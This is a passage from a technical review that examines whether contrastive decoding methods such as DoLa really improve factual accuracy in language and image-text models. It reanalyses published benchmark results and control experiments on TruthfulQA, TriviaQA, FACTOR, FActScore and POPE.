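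A year later, Sakai and colleagues tested DoLa on the same Mistral model and on Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B, and reported large gains. In both models, MC1 and MC3 rose by about four points and MC2 by about eight. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Sakai and colleagues scored the answers without the softmax. Their formula for DoLa includes it, but they say they followed the original evaluation protocol, which leaves it out for multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

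Their DoLa scores also seem to depend more on the answers than on the models. Among the seven smallest models they tested, plain MC3 scores range from 20.6% to 26.3%, but DoLa scores range only from 29.7% to 31.1%. The MC2 range narrows similarly, from 40.4–49.1% to 55.5–57.7%, leaving out Gemma-2-2B, whose MC2 of 3.0% was probably a numerical failure. With DoLa, Llama-3.2-3B scores within two points of Llama-3.1-8B on all three metrics.

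Seven models from four developers are unlikely to have almost the same amount of hidden knowledge for DoLa to bring out. But the relative lengths of the answers are much the same for every model, so if a bonus for length decides most of the rankings, every model should get about the same score. Counting the tokens in TruthfulQA's true and false answers would test this explanation, as would scoring the Mistral run with and without the softmax.

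Yu and colleagues found no truthfulness gains in chat models. DoLa lowered MC2 and MC3 in all four models they tested. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MC2 fell from 58.6% to 56.7% and MC3 from 30.2% to 27.7%, while MC1 stayed at about 39%. The largest drop was four points, in MC3 for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

### More answers, and more false ones

The multiple-choice scores can't show whether a model would have answered at all. In the open-ended test, LLaMA-33B's combined score rose by 17 points although its truthful rate fell, because refusals dropped from 38.1% of answers to 8.2%. The tests by Yu and colleagues show the same trade in newer models. The table gives percentages for plain decoding first and DoLa second:

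| Model | False answers | Uninformative answers | True share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B | 37.5 / 43.6 | 31.0 / 7.6 | 46 / 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.1 / 20.9 | 58.0 / 33.5 | 73 / 69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.2 / 28.0 | 55.3 / 25.8 | 66 / 62 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.6 / 42.7 | 48.7 / 10.8 | 48 / 52 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 21.8 / 21.9 | 23.5 / 8.9 | 72 / 76 |

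The last column is calculated from the published rates. For the four newer models, the calculation assumes that every uninformative answer counted as truthful, as nearly all of LLaMA-33B's did.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the 790 questions that Yu and colleagues used, DoLa produced 193 fewer uninformative answers and 77 more false ones, nearly doubling the number of errors. Under the same assumption, about 60% of the additional informative answers were true. Users who want an attempt at every question might accept that trade, but it is a problem for those who rely on the model to decline to answer when it is unsure.

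The combined score hides this choice. DoLa raised the same model's combined score from 37.3% to 52.6% but lowered its truthful rate from 88.9% to 79.1%. Yu and colleagues calculate the combined score by multiplying the overall truthful and informative rates, whereas the figures in *DoLa* fit a count of the answers that are both. The score rises under either method. Only 42% of the greedy answers were informative, so at most 42% could have been both, while the two rates with DoLa imply that at least 45.6% were.

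The last column contains the best open-ended evidence for DoLa. The share of LLaMA-33B's informative answers that were true rose from 46% to 53%, so DoLa did more than make the model answer more often. The share also rose in the other three original LLaMA models, from 28% to 42% at 7B, from 35% to 47% at 13B and from 41% to 52% at 65B. Among the newer models, it rose slightly in two and fell slightly in two.

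The repetition penalty makes even these comparisons uncertain. Yu and colleagues followed DoLa in applying a penalty of 1.2 to their own method, but they do not say whether they applied it to greedy decoding. If DoLa had the penalty and greedy decoding did not, the penalty could explain many of the missing refusals, because their prompt also contains the phrase "I have no comment" and the penalty discourages repeating it. Running greedy decoding with the same penalty would separate the penalty's effect from DoLa's.

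A method can also look better on this test by refusing more often. Das and colleagues describe a question on which LLaMA-33B was likely to repeat a falsehood, and their extrapolation method declined to answer. They give this as the reason for the method's high refusal rate in the 33B and 65B models. Either pattern can raise the combined score, depending on the model.

The automatic judges also add some noise. In another example from Das and colleagues, the question is what elephants think of humans. With DoLa, the model answered that elephants ignore us, which the judges marked as neither true nor informative. With the other method, it answered that elephants don't think of us, and received full marks for both, although the two answers seem factually equivalent.

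Chuang and colleagues used fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 as judges. OpenAI has since withdrawn that service, so nobody can exactly repeat the measurement behind the gain of 12 to 17 points. Yu and colleagues used judges based on Llama 2 7B instead, and Da Silva and colleagues skipped the open-ended test because the original judges were unavailable.

### What TruthfulQA rewards

TruthfulQA's questions are about popular misconceptions, and the true answer to many of them is to reject the premise. One question in *DoLa* asks what methods people can use to contact the dead. Plain LLaMA-33B listed séances, Ouija boards and mediums, which counted as false. With DoLa, it answered that there is no known scientific way to do so, which counted as true. The plain model probably didn't lack any fact here. It described what people try, but its answer was judged on whether those methods work.

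Other corrections are more substantial. The plain model's answer was to wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person, while its answer with DoLa was that one can go to the police immediately. DoLa also changed the model's explanation of why chameleons change colour, from blending in with their surroundings to communication and protection. Both changes correct widespread errors, and the first could matter a great deal to someone. But they concern a narrow class of errors, in which a familiar false belief competes with the truth, which is different from getting an obscure painter's birthplace wrong.

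This choice of questions also affects what a score means. If a question has as many true as false reference answers, a random ranking gives an average MC2 of 50%. Plain LLaMA-7B scored 40.6%, because the questions were written to make false answers attractive. A method that merely weakens the model's preferences can therefore raise the score towards 50% without adding or recovering any knowledge. With the softmax, DoLa reached 52.2% on that model. MC1 is harder to raise this way because the best true answer has to score higher than every false one, so the six-point rise in MC1 is the more convincing result.

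Another weakness of the test is that the wording of an answer often indicates whether it is true. TurnTrout's decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. Any change in decoding that happens to favour the wording of true answers will therefore look like an increase in truthfulness. The telling features include length and cautious phrasing, and a contrast between layers or models could easily change how much probability a model gives to cautious answers.

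The revised version of TruthfulQA gives each question one true and one false option. Its scores are easier to interpret because chance is 50% on every question and no scores have to be summed across answers. None of the DoLa tests described above used it. Yu and colleagues used a 790-question set instead of the original 817, but kept the older metrics. The revision would not fix the softmax problem, because the two options can still differ in length.

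### Plain factual questions

If DoLa brings out stored facts, it should also help on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the model has to produce a name or a date. Yu and colleagues measured plain DoLa against greedy decoding with two scores for each test. Their exact-match score counts correct answers, and F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of an accepted one:

| Model | TriviaQA: exact match | TriviaQA: F1 | Natural Questions: exact match | Natural Questions: F1 |
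|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.0 / 67.3 | 66.3 / 65.4 | 37.0 / 37.3 | 34.9 / 33.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.3 / 52.3 | 51.8 / 51.8 | 30.8 / 31.0 | 28.5 / 28.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 33.4 / 33.4 | 33.6 / 33.7 | 18.8 / 18.8 | 17.3 / 17.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 65.6 / 65.5 | 64.9 / 64.4 | 34.8 / 35.0 | 33.2 / 32.5 |

None of the eight changes in exact-match score is larger than 0.4 points, which is about the standard error of a single TriviaQA score.

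Even the small gains may not mean that the models recall more facts. A strict exact-match score can't be higher than F1, because any answer that matches exactly also gets full marks for F1. The exact-match score reported here is usually higher, so it must accept looser matches, probably any answer that contains an accepted one. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DoLa slightly raised this score on both tests while F1 fell by about one point. Longer answers would have both effects, because they are more likely to contain the right name but also include more words that don't match.

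Jin and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral chat models on the same two benchmarks and found that DoLa changed scores by between −2.1 and +1.5 points. Across both studies, which together cover seven models, DoLa scored higher in 10 of 14 comparisons and lower in the other 4. The average gain is 0.2 points, which is too small to notice in use. It is also far below the double-digit gains on TruthfulQA, although both kinds of test are supposed to measure factual accuracy.

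These results provide little evidence about the original LLaMA models, on which DoLa did best. Chuang and colleagues did not test those models on TriviaQA or Natural Questions. Running LLaMA-7B on those benchmarks would be particularly informative, since it is the model whose TruthfulQA gain has held up.

### Settings chosen for each test

DoLa users have to choose a range of layers, and the best range differs between benchmarks. Chuang's *Code for the paper "DoLa"*, which supports only the original LLaMA models, gives separate commands for each benchmark, with upper layers for TruthfulQA and lower layers for everything else. Someone using DoLa on a mixture of real questions has to settle on one range, so the published scores reflect better conditions than most users will have.

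However, this tuning seems to have little effect. For TruthfulQA, Chuang and colleagues chose the range of candidate layers for each half of the questions by testing on the other half, which largely prevents them from fitting the settings to the answers. Using all the layers as candidates gave nearly the same scores.

Yu and colleagues tested this directly on three Llama chat models by taking the range that worked best on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and using it for TriviaQA, Natural Questions, StrategyQA and GSM8K. Most of DoLa's scores stayed within half a point of their tuned values. The largest change was on GSM8K, where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 64.7% instead of 66.4%, falling from slightly above greedy decoding's 66.0% to below it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct also fell just below greedy decoding on GSM8K. DoLa's gains in these models are so small that even a slightly unsuitable range can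 make it worse than greedy decoding.

### FACTOR

FACTOR gives DoLa better support. Sakai and colleagues repeated the original tests and added newer models:

| Model | Wiki: plain | Wiki: DoLa | News: plain | News: DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3 | 62.1 | 58.2 | 61.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 62.5 | 66.2 | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| LLaMA-33B | 68.3 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 72.1 | 70.4 | 62.8 | 63.5 |
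| Gemma-7B | 60.5 | 63.3 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.6 | 64.6 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 75.9 |

The results for the two smallest LLaMA models closely match the original ones. At 33B and 65B, the gains on news passages are smaller than Chuang and colleagues reported. On encyclopedia passages, the 65B model lost 1.7 points, whereas it gained 0.2 in the original test.

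Sakai and colleagues rounded the weights of the two largest models to 8-bit numbers to save memory. This barely changed the plain 65B score (72.1% against 72.2%), but ratios of small probabilities may be more sensitive to rounding. DoLa's loss at 65B is also only about twice the standard error of a single score, so it is weak evidence of harm. The results do confirm that the encyclopedia gain fades as the original LLaMA models grow.

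The best sign that DoLa can still improve newer models is that Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gained three to four points on the encyclopedia part of FACTOR. This part has 2,994 questions, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. On news passages, the same models gained less than a point, consistent with the results of Da Silva and colleagues, who tested only the news part. Without DoLa, the models already score about 75% on news, which leaves less room for improvement, but nobody has explained the difference.

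The missing softmax probably didn't cause the FACTOR gains. Da Silva and colleagues say the original FACTOR scores were calculated without it, but *DoLa* says only multiple-choice TruthfulQA was scored that way. This disagreement matters little for LLaMA-7B on news, where the original score was 62.0% and Da Silva and colleagues got 63% with the softmax.

### Biographies

Long-form results are scarce and contradictory. On FActScore, the biography test, DoLa lowered Llama 2 7B Chat's score from 63.8% to 61.3%. Bi and colleagues report that DoLa raised the 13B version's score from 52.5% to 59.8%.

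DoLa changed how often the models replied as well as what they wrote, which is a simple explanation for both results. According to Jin and colleagues, the test contains 500 names. The 7B model wrote about 188 biographies with plain decoding and 204 with DoLa. Even if DoLa made no difference to the accuracy of the first 188, the average would fall to 61.3% if the additional 16 were 32% accurate, which is plausible for people the model has little information about.

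The number of biographies from the 13B model fell instead, from 385 to 279. If the remaining biographies kept their accuracy and the 106 missing ones had been 33% accurate, the average would rise to 59.8%. Nearly the same figure therefore accounts for the fall in one model's average accuracy and the rise in the other's, without a change in the accuracy of any biography. This doesn't prove that DoLa had no effect on accuracy. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two methods using only the people the model wrote about under both.

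## Control experiments that replace the contrast with a bare mask or with noise

Besides comparing two sets of scores, a contrastive method removes unlikely tokens and can make one kind of answer more common regardless of the question. A control experiment keeps such a side effect but drops the contrast, to measure how much of the gain remains. The strictest controls come from work on models that answer questions about images, where contrastive decoding is commonly used to reduce descriptions of objects that aren't there.

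### Amateurs that see less of the picture

In the image methods, the expert and the amateur are the same model, and the amateur gets a worse input. The three most studied methods worsen it in different ways:

- Visual contrastive decoding adds random noise to the image.
- Instruction contrastive decoding leaves the image alone and puts a misleading instruction before the question.
- Self-introspective decoding discards most of the image after the early layers and keeps only the parts that received the least attention.

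The amateur should then rely less on the picture and more on which objects usually appear together. If a model reports a fork because the picture shows a plate, the amateur should score "fork" even higher, so subtracting its scores should make the error less likely. All three methods use the plausibility mask, usually with $\alpha = 0.1$.

The main benchmark, POPE, consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for half of them. The other half are about absent objects, chosen in one of three ways: at random, because they are common, or because they often occur alongside objects in the image. The last way, called adversarial, produces the hardest questions.

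### More "yes" answers

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, compared these methods with two crude ways of producing more "yes" answers, neither of which helps the model interpret the image. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image-and-text model, with greedy decoding on COCO photographs. The two middle columns are calculated from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers.

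| Method | Accuracy, random objects | "Yes" to absent objects | "No" to present objects | Accuracy, adversarial objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.1 | 2.1 | 23.7 | 83.6 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6 | 7.8 | 15.0 | 81.9 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 87.9 | 4.5 | 19.7 | 82.3 |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 83.7 |
| "Yes" when the probabilities are close | 89.6 | 4.6 | 16.2 | 83.6 |

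Visual contrastive decoding raised accuracy on random objects but made hallucinated objects almost four times as common. The plain model's usual mistake was to miss objects that were present, so the additional "yes" answers corrected more errors than they caused. On adversarial objects, where a false "yes" is more likely, the additional "yes" answers lowered accuracy. The rule for close probabilities did better than both contrastive methods on both random and adversarial objects.

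Subtracting the amateur's scores pushes the expert towards "yes" because the amateur leans towards "no". With a noised image, the amateur answered "yes" to only 28% of the random-object questions, because it could no longer see many of the objects. The noise mostly made the model overlook real objects, although it was meant to make it report absent ones.

### The mask under sampling

Many of the published gains for contrastive decoding are measured against ordinary sampling, which is a poor way to answer a yes-or-no question. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked about a mobile phone that isn't in the picture. Greedy decoding always gets this right, while sampling gets it wrong about one time in eleven. The mask removes any answer with less than a tenth of the top probability, here 9.12%, so sampling can only produce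 "no".

Sampling with the mask can still give a different answer from greedy decoding. With two candidates and $\alpha = 0.1$, the mask removes the weaker one only if its probability is below one eleventh. Yin and colleagues' scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO roughly fit this. On random objects, accuracy was 83.6% with sampling, 85.4% with sampling and the mask, and 87.1% with greedy decoding. The mask alone recovered about half of the accuracy lost to sampling, and it did the same on the other two object selections.

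Yin and colleagues also tested three models on a second set of images, GQA, where the plain answers were closer to an even split between "yes" and "no", so extra "yes" answers should help less. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and selection, the gain over plain sampling was 2.0 points for visual contrastive decoding, 1.4 for the mask alone, 1.2 for self-introspective decoding and 0.9 for instruction contrastive decoding. They conclude that the mask accounts for nearly all of the gains. That fits the results for self-introspective and instruction contrastive decoding, but visual contrastive decoding beat the mask in all nine combinations, sometimes by only 0.1 points. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, turning off sampling worked better than any of these methods. Its greedy accuracy on the three selections was 89.4%, 84.0% and 80.9%, compared with 86.6%, 78.7% and 76.4% for visual contrastive decoding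 with sampling.

### Testing the shift layer by layer

These comparisons look only at final answers. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, looked inside the model. A correction for hallucination should push harder against "yes" when the object is absent than when it is present, and they tested whether it does. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. At each layer $\ell$, they applied the output head and took the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", which they call the margin. The shift is the expert's margin minus the amateur's:

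$$\Delta_\ell = m_\ell^{e} - m_\ell^{a}.$$

At a contrast strength of 1, the method adds $\Delta$ at the last layer to the expert's margin, so a negative shift makes "yes" less likely. The plain model answered "yes" wrongly to about 260 questions and correctly to 3,453. These answers were ranked by how strongly the shift opposed "yes". The AUC of this ranking is the chance that a random hallucinated answer ranks above a random correct one. It is 0.5 if the shift is unrelated to hallucination and 1 if every hallucinated answer ranks above every correct one.

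| Method | AUC at the last layer | Average shift, hallucinated "yes" | Average shift, correct "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

For visual contrastive decoding, the AUC was indistinguishable from chance, and the shift moved 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes". Instruction contrastive decoding shifted answers in the right direction, but far too weakly to overcome the typical margin of about 3.2. Self-introspective decoding shifted both groups towards "yes" on average, which is right for the correct answers but wrong for the hallucinated ones, although it shifted the hallucinated ones only about half as much.

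Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect from the hidden state whether the object was present, and it was already accurate at layer 8 of 32. A shift built from the classifier's output reached an AUC of about 0.89, which shows that the test could detect a real effect and that the model contains the information a good correction would need. The amateurs contain much of the same information, so the subtraction largely cancels it. This is clearest for instruction contrastive decoding, whose amateur receives the whole image.

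Bendre and colleagues also report that hallucination status explains less than 3% of the variation in the shift at every layer, and they call the relationship too weak to be useful. This percentage understates the relationship because only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinated, and a rare category can't explain much variation. If the shifts for hallucinated and other answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.69 corresponds to about 3% here, but would correspond to 11% if the groups were the same size. Hallucination status would explain only about 16% of the variation even in the shift built from the classifier. For self-introspective decoding, the percentage therefore adds no information beyond the AUC, which shows a modest but real relationship.

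Their next control replaced the shift with one constant for all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.0 to 85.9% for the three methods. They chose it on the test questions, but a single number leaves little room for overfitting. They also gave every question the method's average shift. This raised accuracy from 85.0% to 86.5% for visual contrastive decoding and from 85.9% to 86.4% for self-introspective decoding, so the variation from question to question was lowering accuracy. They did not try correcting the overall push towards "yes" while keeping the variation, which would be a fairer test of self-introspective decoding.

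### Noise in place of the contrast

Bendre and colleagues also had three models describe 500 photographs. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one absent object, so lower is better:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
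| Sampling with the mask alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

With 500 descriptions, each figure has a standard error of about two points. Greedy decoding was best throughout. In Qwen and InternVL, the mask alone did better than either full method, though both include the same mask, so the subtraction apparently undid some of the mask's benefit.

For LLaVA, they then kept the mask but replaced the contrast with random numbers from a normal distribution with the same average and spread. With noise matched to visual contrastive decoding, the rate fell to 51.4%, clearly better than with that method itself. With noise matched to self-introspective decoding, it fell to 51.5%, about as good as with that method.

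This is less surprising than it sounds, because the noise was weak compared with the randomness of sampling. Sampling from a softmax is mathematically the same as adding a random number with a standard deviation of 1.28 to every logit and taking the highest. The noise matched to visual contrastive decoding had a standard deviation of 0.38. Added separately to each token, it raises the total only to

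$$\sqrt{1.28^2 + 0.38^2} = 1.34,$$

roughly a 4% increase in temperature. If all tokens shared one random number at each step, it would cancel in the softmax and have no effect. Either way, the noise control is close to sampling with the mask alone. It shows that the contrast added nothing useful on this model, but it isn't independent of the mask result.

### Some image contrasts do favour the real object

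Bendre and colleagues also recorded how the contrast changed the logits of object words among the ten most likely tokens. In seven of nine combinations of model and method, the logits of most real objects and most absent ones moved in the same direction, which they take as evidence that the contrast doesn't distinguish real objects from absent ones. But the contrast's effect on the choice between two words depends only on the difference between their logit changes. By that measure, self-introspective decoding favoured real objects in all three models, by an average of 0.3 to 0.7 logits. The other two methods showed almost no difference.

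Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this difference directly in *CONCOR*. They used 2,000 photographs to build multiple-choice questions with five possible objects each, and read the logits before applying the mask. The contrast helps if it raises the real object's logit more than it raises those of the absent objects on average. The table gives the percentage of single-answer questions where the contrast helped. AvisC, a fourth method, also weakens the visual input according to attention.

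| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | InstructBLIP-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | 41.6 | 60.8 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 93.6 | 83.3 | 42.4 | 5.6 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 74.7 | 97.0 | 75.1 | 88.3 |
| AvisC | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 92.0 |

Visual contrastive decoding again did no better than chance in most models. AvisC and self-introspective decoding scored consistently high, so an image contrast can favour the right answer without the mask or a preference for "yes". In Chen and colleagues' own yes-or-no test, AvisC found more of the objects that were present (76.0% against 74.4%) and reported fewer that were absent (7.0% against 8.1%). A general preference for "yes" would have raised both rates.

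However, an amateur that is merely less certain than the expert can also produce a high figure. If each of its logits is half the expert's, subtracting them strengthens the expert's existing preferences, which helps the real object whenever the expert already favours it. That would improve sampled answers, which Chen and colleagues used for their multiple-choice accuracy scores, but it would not change greedy answers.

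### Why the mask can't explain greedy gains

The mask never removes the expert's top token $i^*$, because for any $\alpha$ up to 1,

$$p_e(i^*) = \max_j p_e(j) \ge \alpha \max_j p_e(j).$$

Without a subtraction, greedy decoding picks the same token at every step, with or without the mask. The mask can change a greedy answer only by limiting which tokens a subtraction may raise.

The mask alone cannot explain many of the gains in text models, because they were measured with greedy decoding, which picks the same token with or without a bare mask. O'Brien and Lewis used greedy decoding when the contrast raised LLaMA-65B's GSM8K score by almost six points, and Chuang and colleagues used it for open-ended TruthfulQA.

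O'Brien and Lewis tested the mask alone on sampled text by setting the contrast strength to zero, keeping $\alpha$ at 0.1 and sampling solutions to GSM8K problems. With one solution per problem, they expected the mask to help by bringing sampling closer to greedy decoding, and it did. When they sampled several solutions and took the most common answer, the mask alone did not help, but full contrastive decoding still did. A majority vote already cancels many of the random errors that the mask prevents. The remaining gain must come from the subtraction, which changes the model's most common answers.

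*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) reports a second mask-only control on text. The experiment used a model of about 100 million parameters to generate training text, then trained new models on a mixture of real and generated text. Compared with training on real text alone, average scores on language tests rose by 3.0% with text from plain sampling, 0.7% with the mask alone and 4.9% with full contrast. On a test of tracking objects through a story, the new models did worse with the mask-only text and better with the contrastive text.

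The same experiment included something close to a random amateur, which was the expert with up to 70% of its attention weights randomly switched off. Subtracting this amateur gave 3.3% at best, barely more than plain sampling, while subtracting an early training checkpoint gave the 4.9%. This suggests that the amateur's particular errors matter. But the experiment measured how useful the text was for training small models, not whether the text was true.

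### Controls still missing for factual text

The image results carry over to text only in part. Text comparisons with a sampled baseline have the same weakness, including Li and colleagues' comparison with top-p sampling and the news summaries from context-aware decoding. But we can't infer what an early layer contains about a birthplace or a date from the finding that an image amateur still detects the object, because damaging an input is different from stopping a computation early.

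On TruthfulQA, DoLa made LLaMA-33B refuse far less often, which is similar to the push towards "yes". A control equivalent to Yin and colleagues' crude prompt would use plain decoding and remove "I have no comment" from the instructions. For multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the equivalent of Bendre and colleagues' constant is a fixed bonus per token, added to the plain log-probability of each answer. If that bonus reproduced DoLa's scores without the softmax, answer length would explain them. A mask-only score would also be informative for multiple choice, because the model scores supplied answers instead of choosing its own tokens, and the mask can penalise those answers.

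As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a noise or random-amateur control for factual accuracy in text. DoLa's random-layer test comes closest, but it still subtracts real layers. Luo and Chen ran a suitable control, but in a study that used a small model's contrast to shorten a large model's reasoning. They shuffled the contrast values among the tokens the large model allowed, which kept the size of the changes but assigned them to the wrong tokens. They report that the shortening depends on which tokens the small model makes less likely.

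The same shuffle would work for DoLa on TriviaQA with greedy decoding. Random changes should ruin more answers than they fix, so a drop in accuracy after shuffling would show that the real contrast carries some information, even though DoLa barely improves the score. If accuracy stayed the same, the contrast would probably be too weak to change many answers. Counting the answers each version changes would make the result easier to interpret.

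## Does layer contrast bring out stored facts or amplify late changes in word preference?

Shuffling DoLa's contrast values would show whether they carry information about the right answer, but not where that information comes from. According to Chuang and colleagues, the later layers supply facts and the subtraction isolates them. A more modest explanation is that the later layers change many words' scores for many reasons, and the subtraction enlarges all of these changes, whether they favour a true answer or a false one.

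### Two accounts and their predictions

Every layer adds to the hidden state, so a token's final logit is roughly its logit at an early layer $M$ plus whatever the later layers contribute. (The normalisation step makes this only approximate.) That contribution has two parts:

$$z_N(i) - z_M(i) = f(i) + g(i).$$

Here $f(i)$ comes from recalling the fact that the question asks for, and $g(i)$ is everything else, such as grammar, style, how common the word is and how confident the model is in general. Among the tokens that pass the mask, DoLa ranks by the left-hand side alone. A true answer $T$ therefore beats a false answer $F$ when

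$$[f(T) - f(F)] + [g(T) - g(F)] > 0.$$

On the *recall account*, the $f$ bracket is positive whenever the model has stored the fact, and it usually outweighs the $g$ bracket. On the *late-change account*, the $g$ bracket is often at least as large and favours the false answer about as often as the true one. Either could be right for a particular question, so the issue is which describes most questions. They make different predictions:

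| Test | Recall account | Late-change account |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that require recall | Accuracy rises where the model has stored the answer | Corrected and spoiled answers roughly cancel out |
| False answers that become likely late | Uncommon when the model knows the truth | Common, and promoted as strongly as true ones |
| Small models | Little effect, because they store few facts | Gains or losses, depending on how the layers change scores |
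| Arbitrary amateurs | Much worse than a layer just below the one that adds the fact | Often nearly as good |

The flat TriviaQA results better fit the view that layer contrast amplifies late changes in word preference, although many corrections offset by as many new errors could also leave the score unchanged. No one appears to have published a count of false answers that gain probability in the late layers.

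Bi and colleagues found that contrast favours answers from memory over answers supplied in the prompt. Both accounts can explain this. Contrast may bring out stored facts, as the recall account holds, or it may only penalise copying. Chuang and colleagues observed that by its middle layers, LLaMA-7B has settled on words it copies from the question, so subtracting an early layer would penalise any copied answer, whether or not the competing answer came from memory.

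### Names and ordinary words

The main measurement behind the view that layer contrast brings out stored facts comes from Chuang and colleagues, who counted which layer's prediction differed most from the final layer's. In LLaMA-7B, the embedding layer differed most for three quarters of ordinary tokens but for only about a third of tokens in names.

Leaving out the tokens for which the embedding layer was furthest makes names and other words look much more alike:

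| Furthest layer, excluding layer 0 | Tokens in names | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| 22 to 28 | 50.0% | 35.4% |
| 30 | 39.4% | 53.0% |

In both groups, nearly nine in ten of the remaining tokens had their furthest layer at 22 or above. Ordinary words were more likely than names to have it at layer 30, just before the end. They also greatly outnumber names, and if they are four out of five tokens, they make up about 60% of those whose furthest layer is 22 or above. Late changes therefore occur in a larger share of names than of ordinary words, but most late changes may have nothing to do with names or facts.

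### What GPT-2 Medium shows

DoLa hardly changed GPT-2 Medium's scores on two of the TruthfulQA metrics, with MC1 going from 23.5% to 22.9% and MC2 from 41.9% to 41.4%. This fits the view that layer contrast brings out stored facts if, as Chuang and colleagues suggest, the model stores too few facts for its layers to differ usefully.

Gera and colleagues' results for the same model count against that explanation. Their contrast raised its accuracy on LAMBADA by 12 points, so its layers do differ in useful ways, although that test requires using context rather than recalling facts. They suggest that the contrast strengthens whatever the higher layers do better, such as using the wider context, and also introduces other biases. This suggestion is close to the late-change account.

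GPT-2 Medium's below-chance scores on FACTOR fit the late-change account, under which layer contrast can lower accuracy as well as raise it. But poor readings of the early layers could also have caused the low scores, so they are only weak evidence against the recall account.

### Subtracting a layer that has not read the question

A more revealing test uses the embedding layer as the only amateur. No later layer has run at that point, so attention has not brought in anything from earlier positions and the prediction depends only on the latest token. The prediction can reflect a few associations with that token, but it is the same after "The capital of Washington State is" as after any other text ending in "is".

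Chuang and colleagues tried this on multiple-choice TruthfulQA with all four LLaMA models:

| Model | MC2: plain | MC2: embedding layer | MC2: DoLa | MC3: plain | MC3: embedding layer | MC3: DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6 | 61.7 | 63.8 | 19.2 | 30.1 | 32.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.3 | 62.3 | 64.9 | 20.8 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | 49.5 | 61.1 | 62.3 | 24.2 | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 46.9 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 22.7 | 31.2 | 34.3 |

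Contrasting with only the embedding layer produced 88 to 94% of DoLa's gain on MC2 and 67 to 84% of its gain on MC3. It also raised LLaMA-7B's MC1 score from 25.6% to 31.6%, compared with 32.2% for DoLa. DoLa's MC1 gain is among the best evidence for the method, but most of that gain does not depend on finding a layer just below the one where the fact appears.

A defender of the recall account could reply that the embedding layer contains no facts, so subtracting it leaves all of the model's knowledge in place. But it leaves all of the model's misconceptions in place too. With the embedding layer as amateur, the score is

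$$\log q_N(i \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) - \log q_0(i \mid x_t),$$

which measures how much more likely the whole text makes a token than the latest word does. When the question is about smashing a mirror, the whole text makes "seven years of bad luck" much more likely, and also makes a denial of the superstition more likely. Nothing in the formula favours the denial. Part of the gain may come from answer length instead, if these scores also omitted the final softmax, as DoLa's did.

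The choice of which layer to subtract matters somewhat. Always subtracting layer 30 gave LLaMA-7B an MC3 score of 40.0%, ten points more than subtracting the embedding layer. If layer contrast works by bringing out stored facts, this would mean that those facts emerge in the last two layers.

Sakai and colleagues also compared which questions the model answered correctly under each layer-selection rule. On LLaMA-33B, DoLa and the rule that picks the layer with the most widely spread attention both chose from layers 40 to 58. They scored 31.9% and 29.0% on MC1, but only 150 questions were right under both rules. Another 111 were right only with DoLa, and 87 only with the attention rule. Changing how a layer was chosen within the same third of the network therefore changed whether the model was right on 198 of the 817 questions.

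If the contrast mainly isolated stored facts, contrasts with nearby layers should bring out mostly the same facts. The overlap was about twice what chance would produce, so the two rules share some signal. Some facts could also enter between the two chosen layers, and only one of the contrasts would capture those. Still, so many changed verdicts suggest that much of what the subtraction amplifies is specific to the layer chosen.

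### Where a recalled fact enters the prediction

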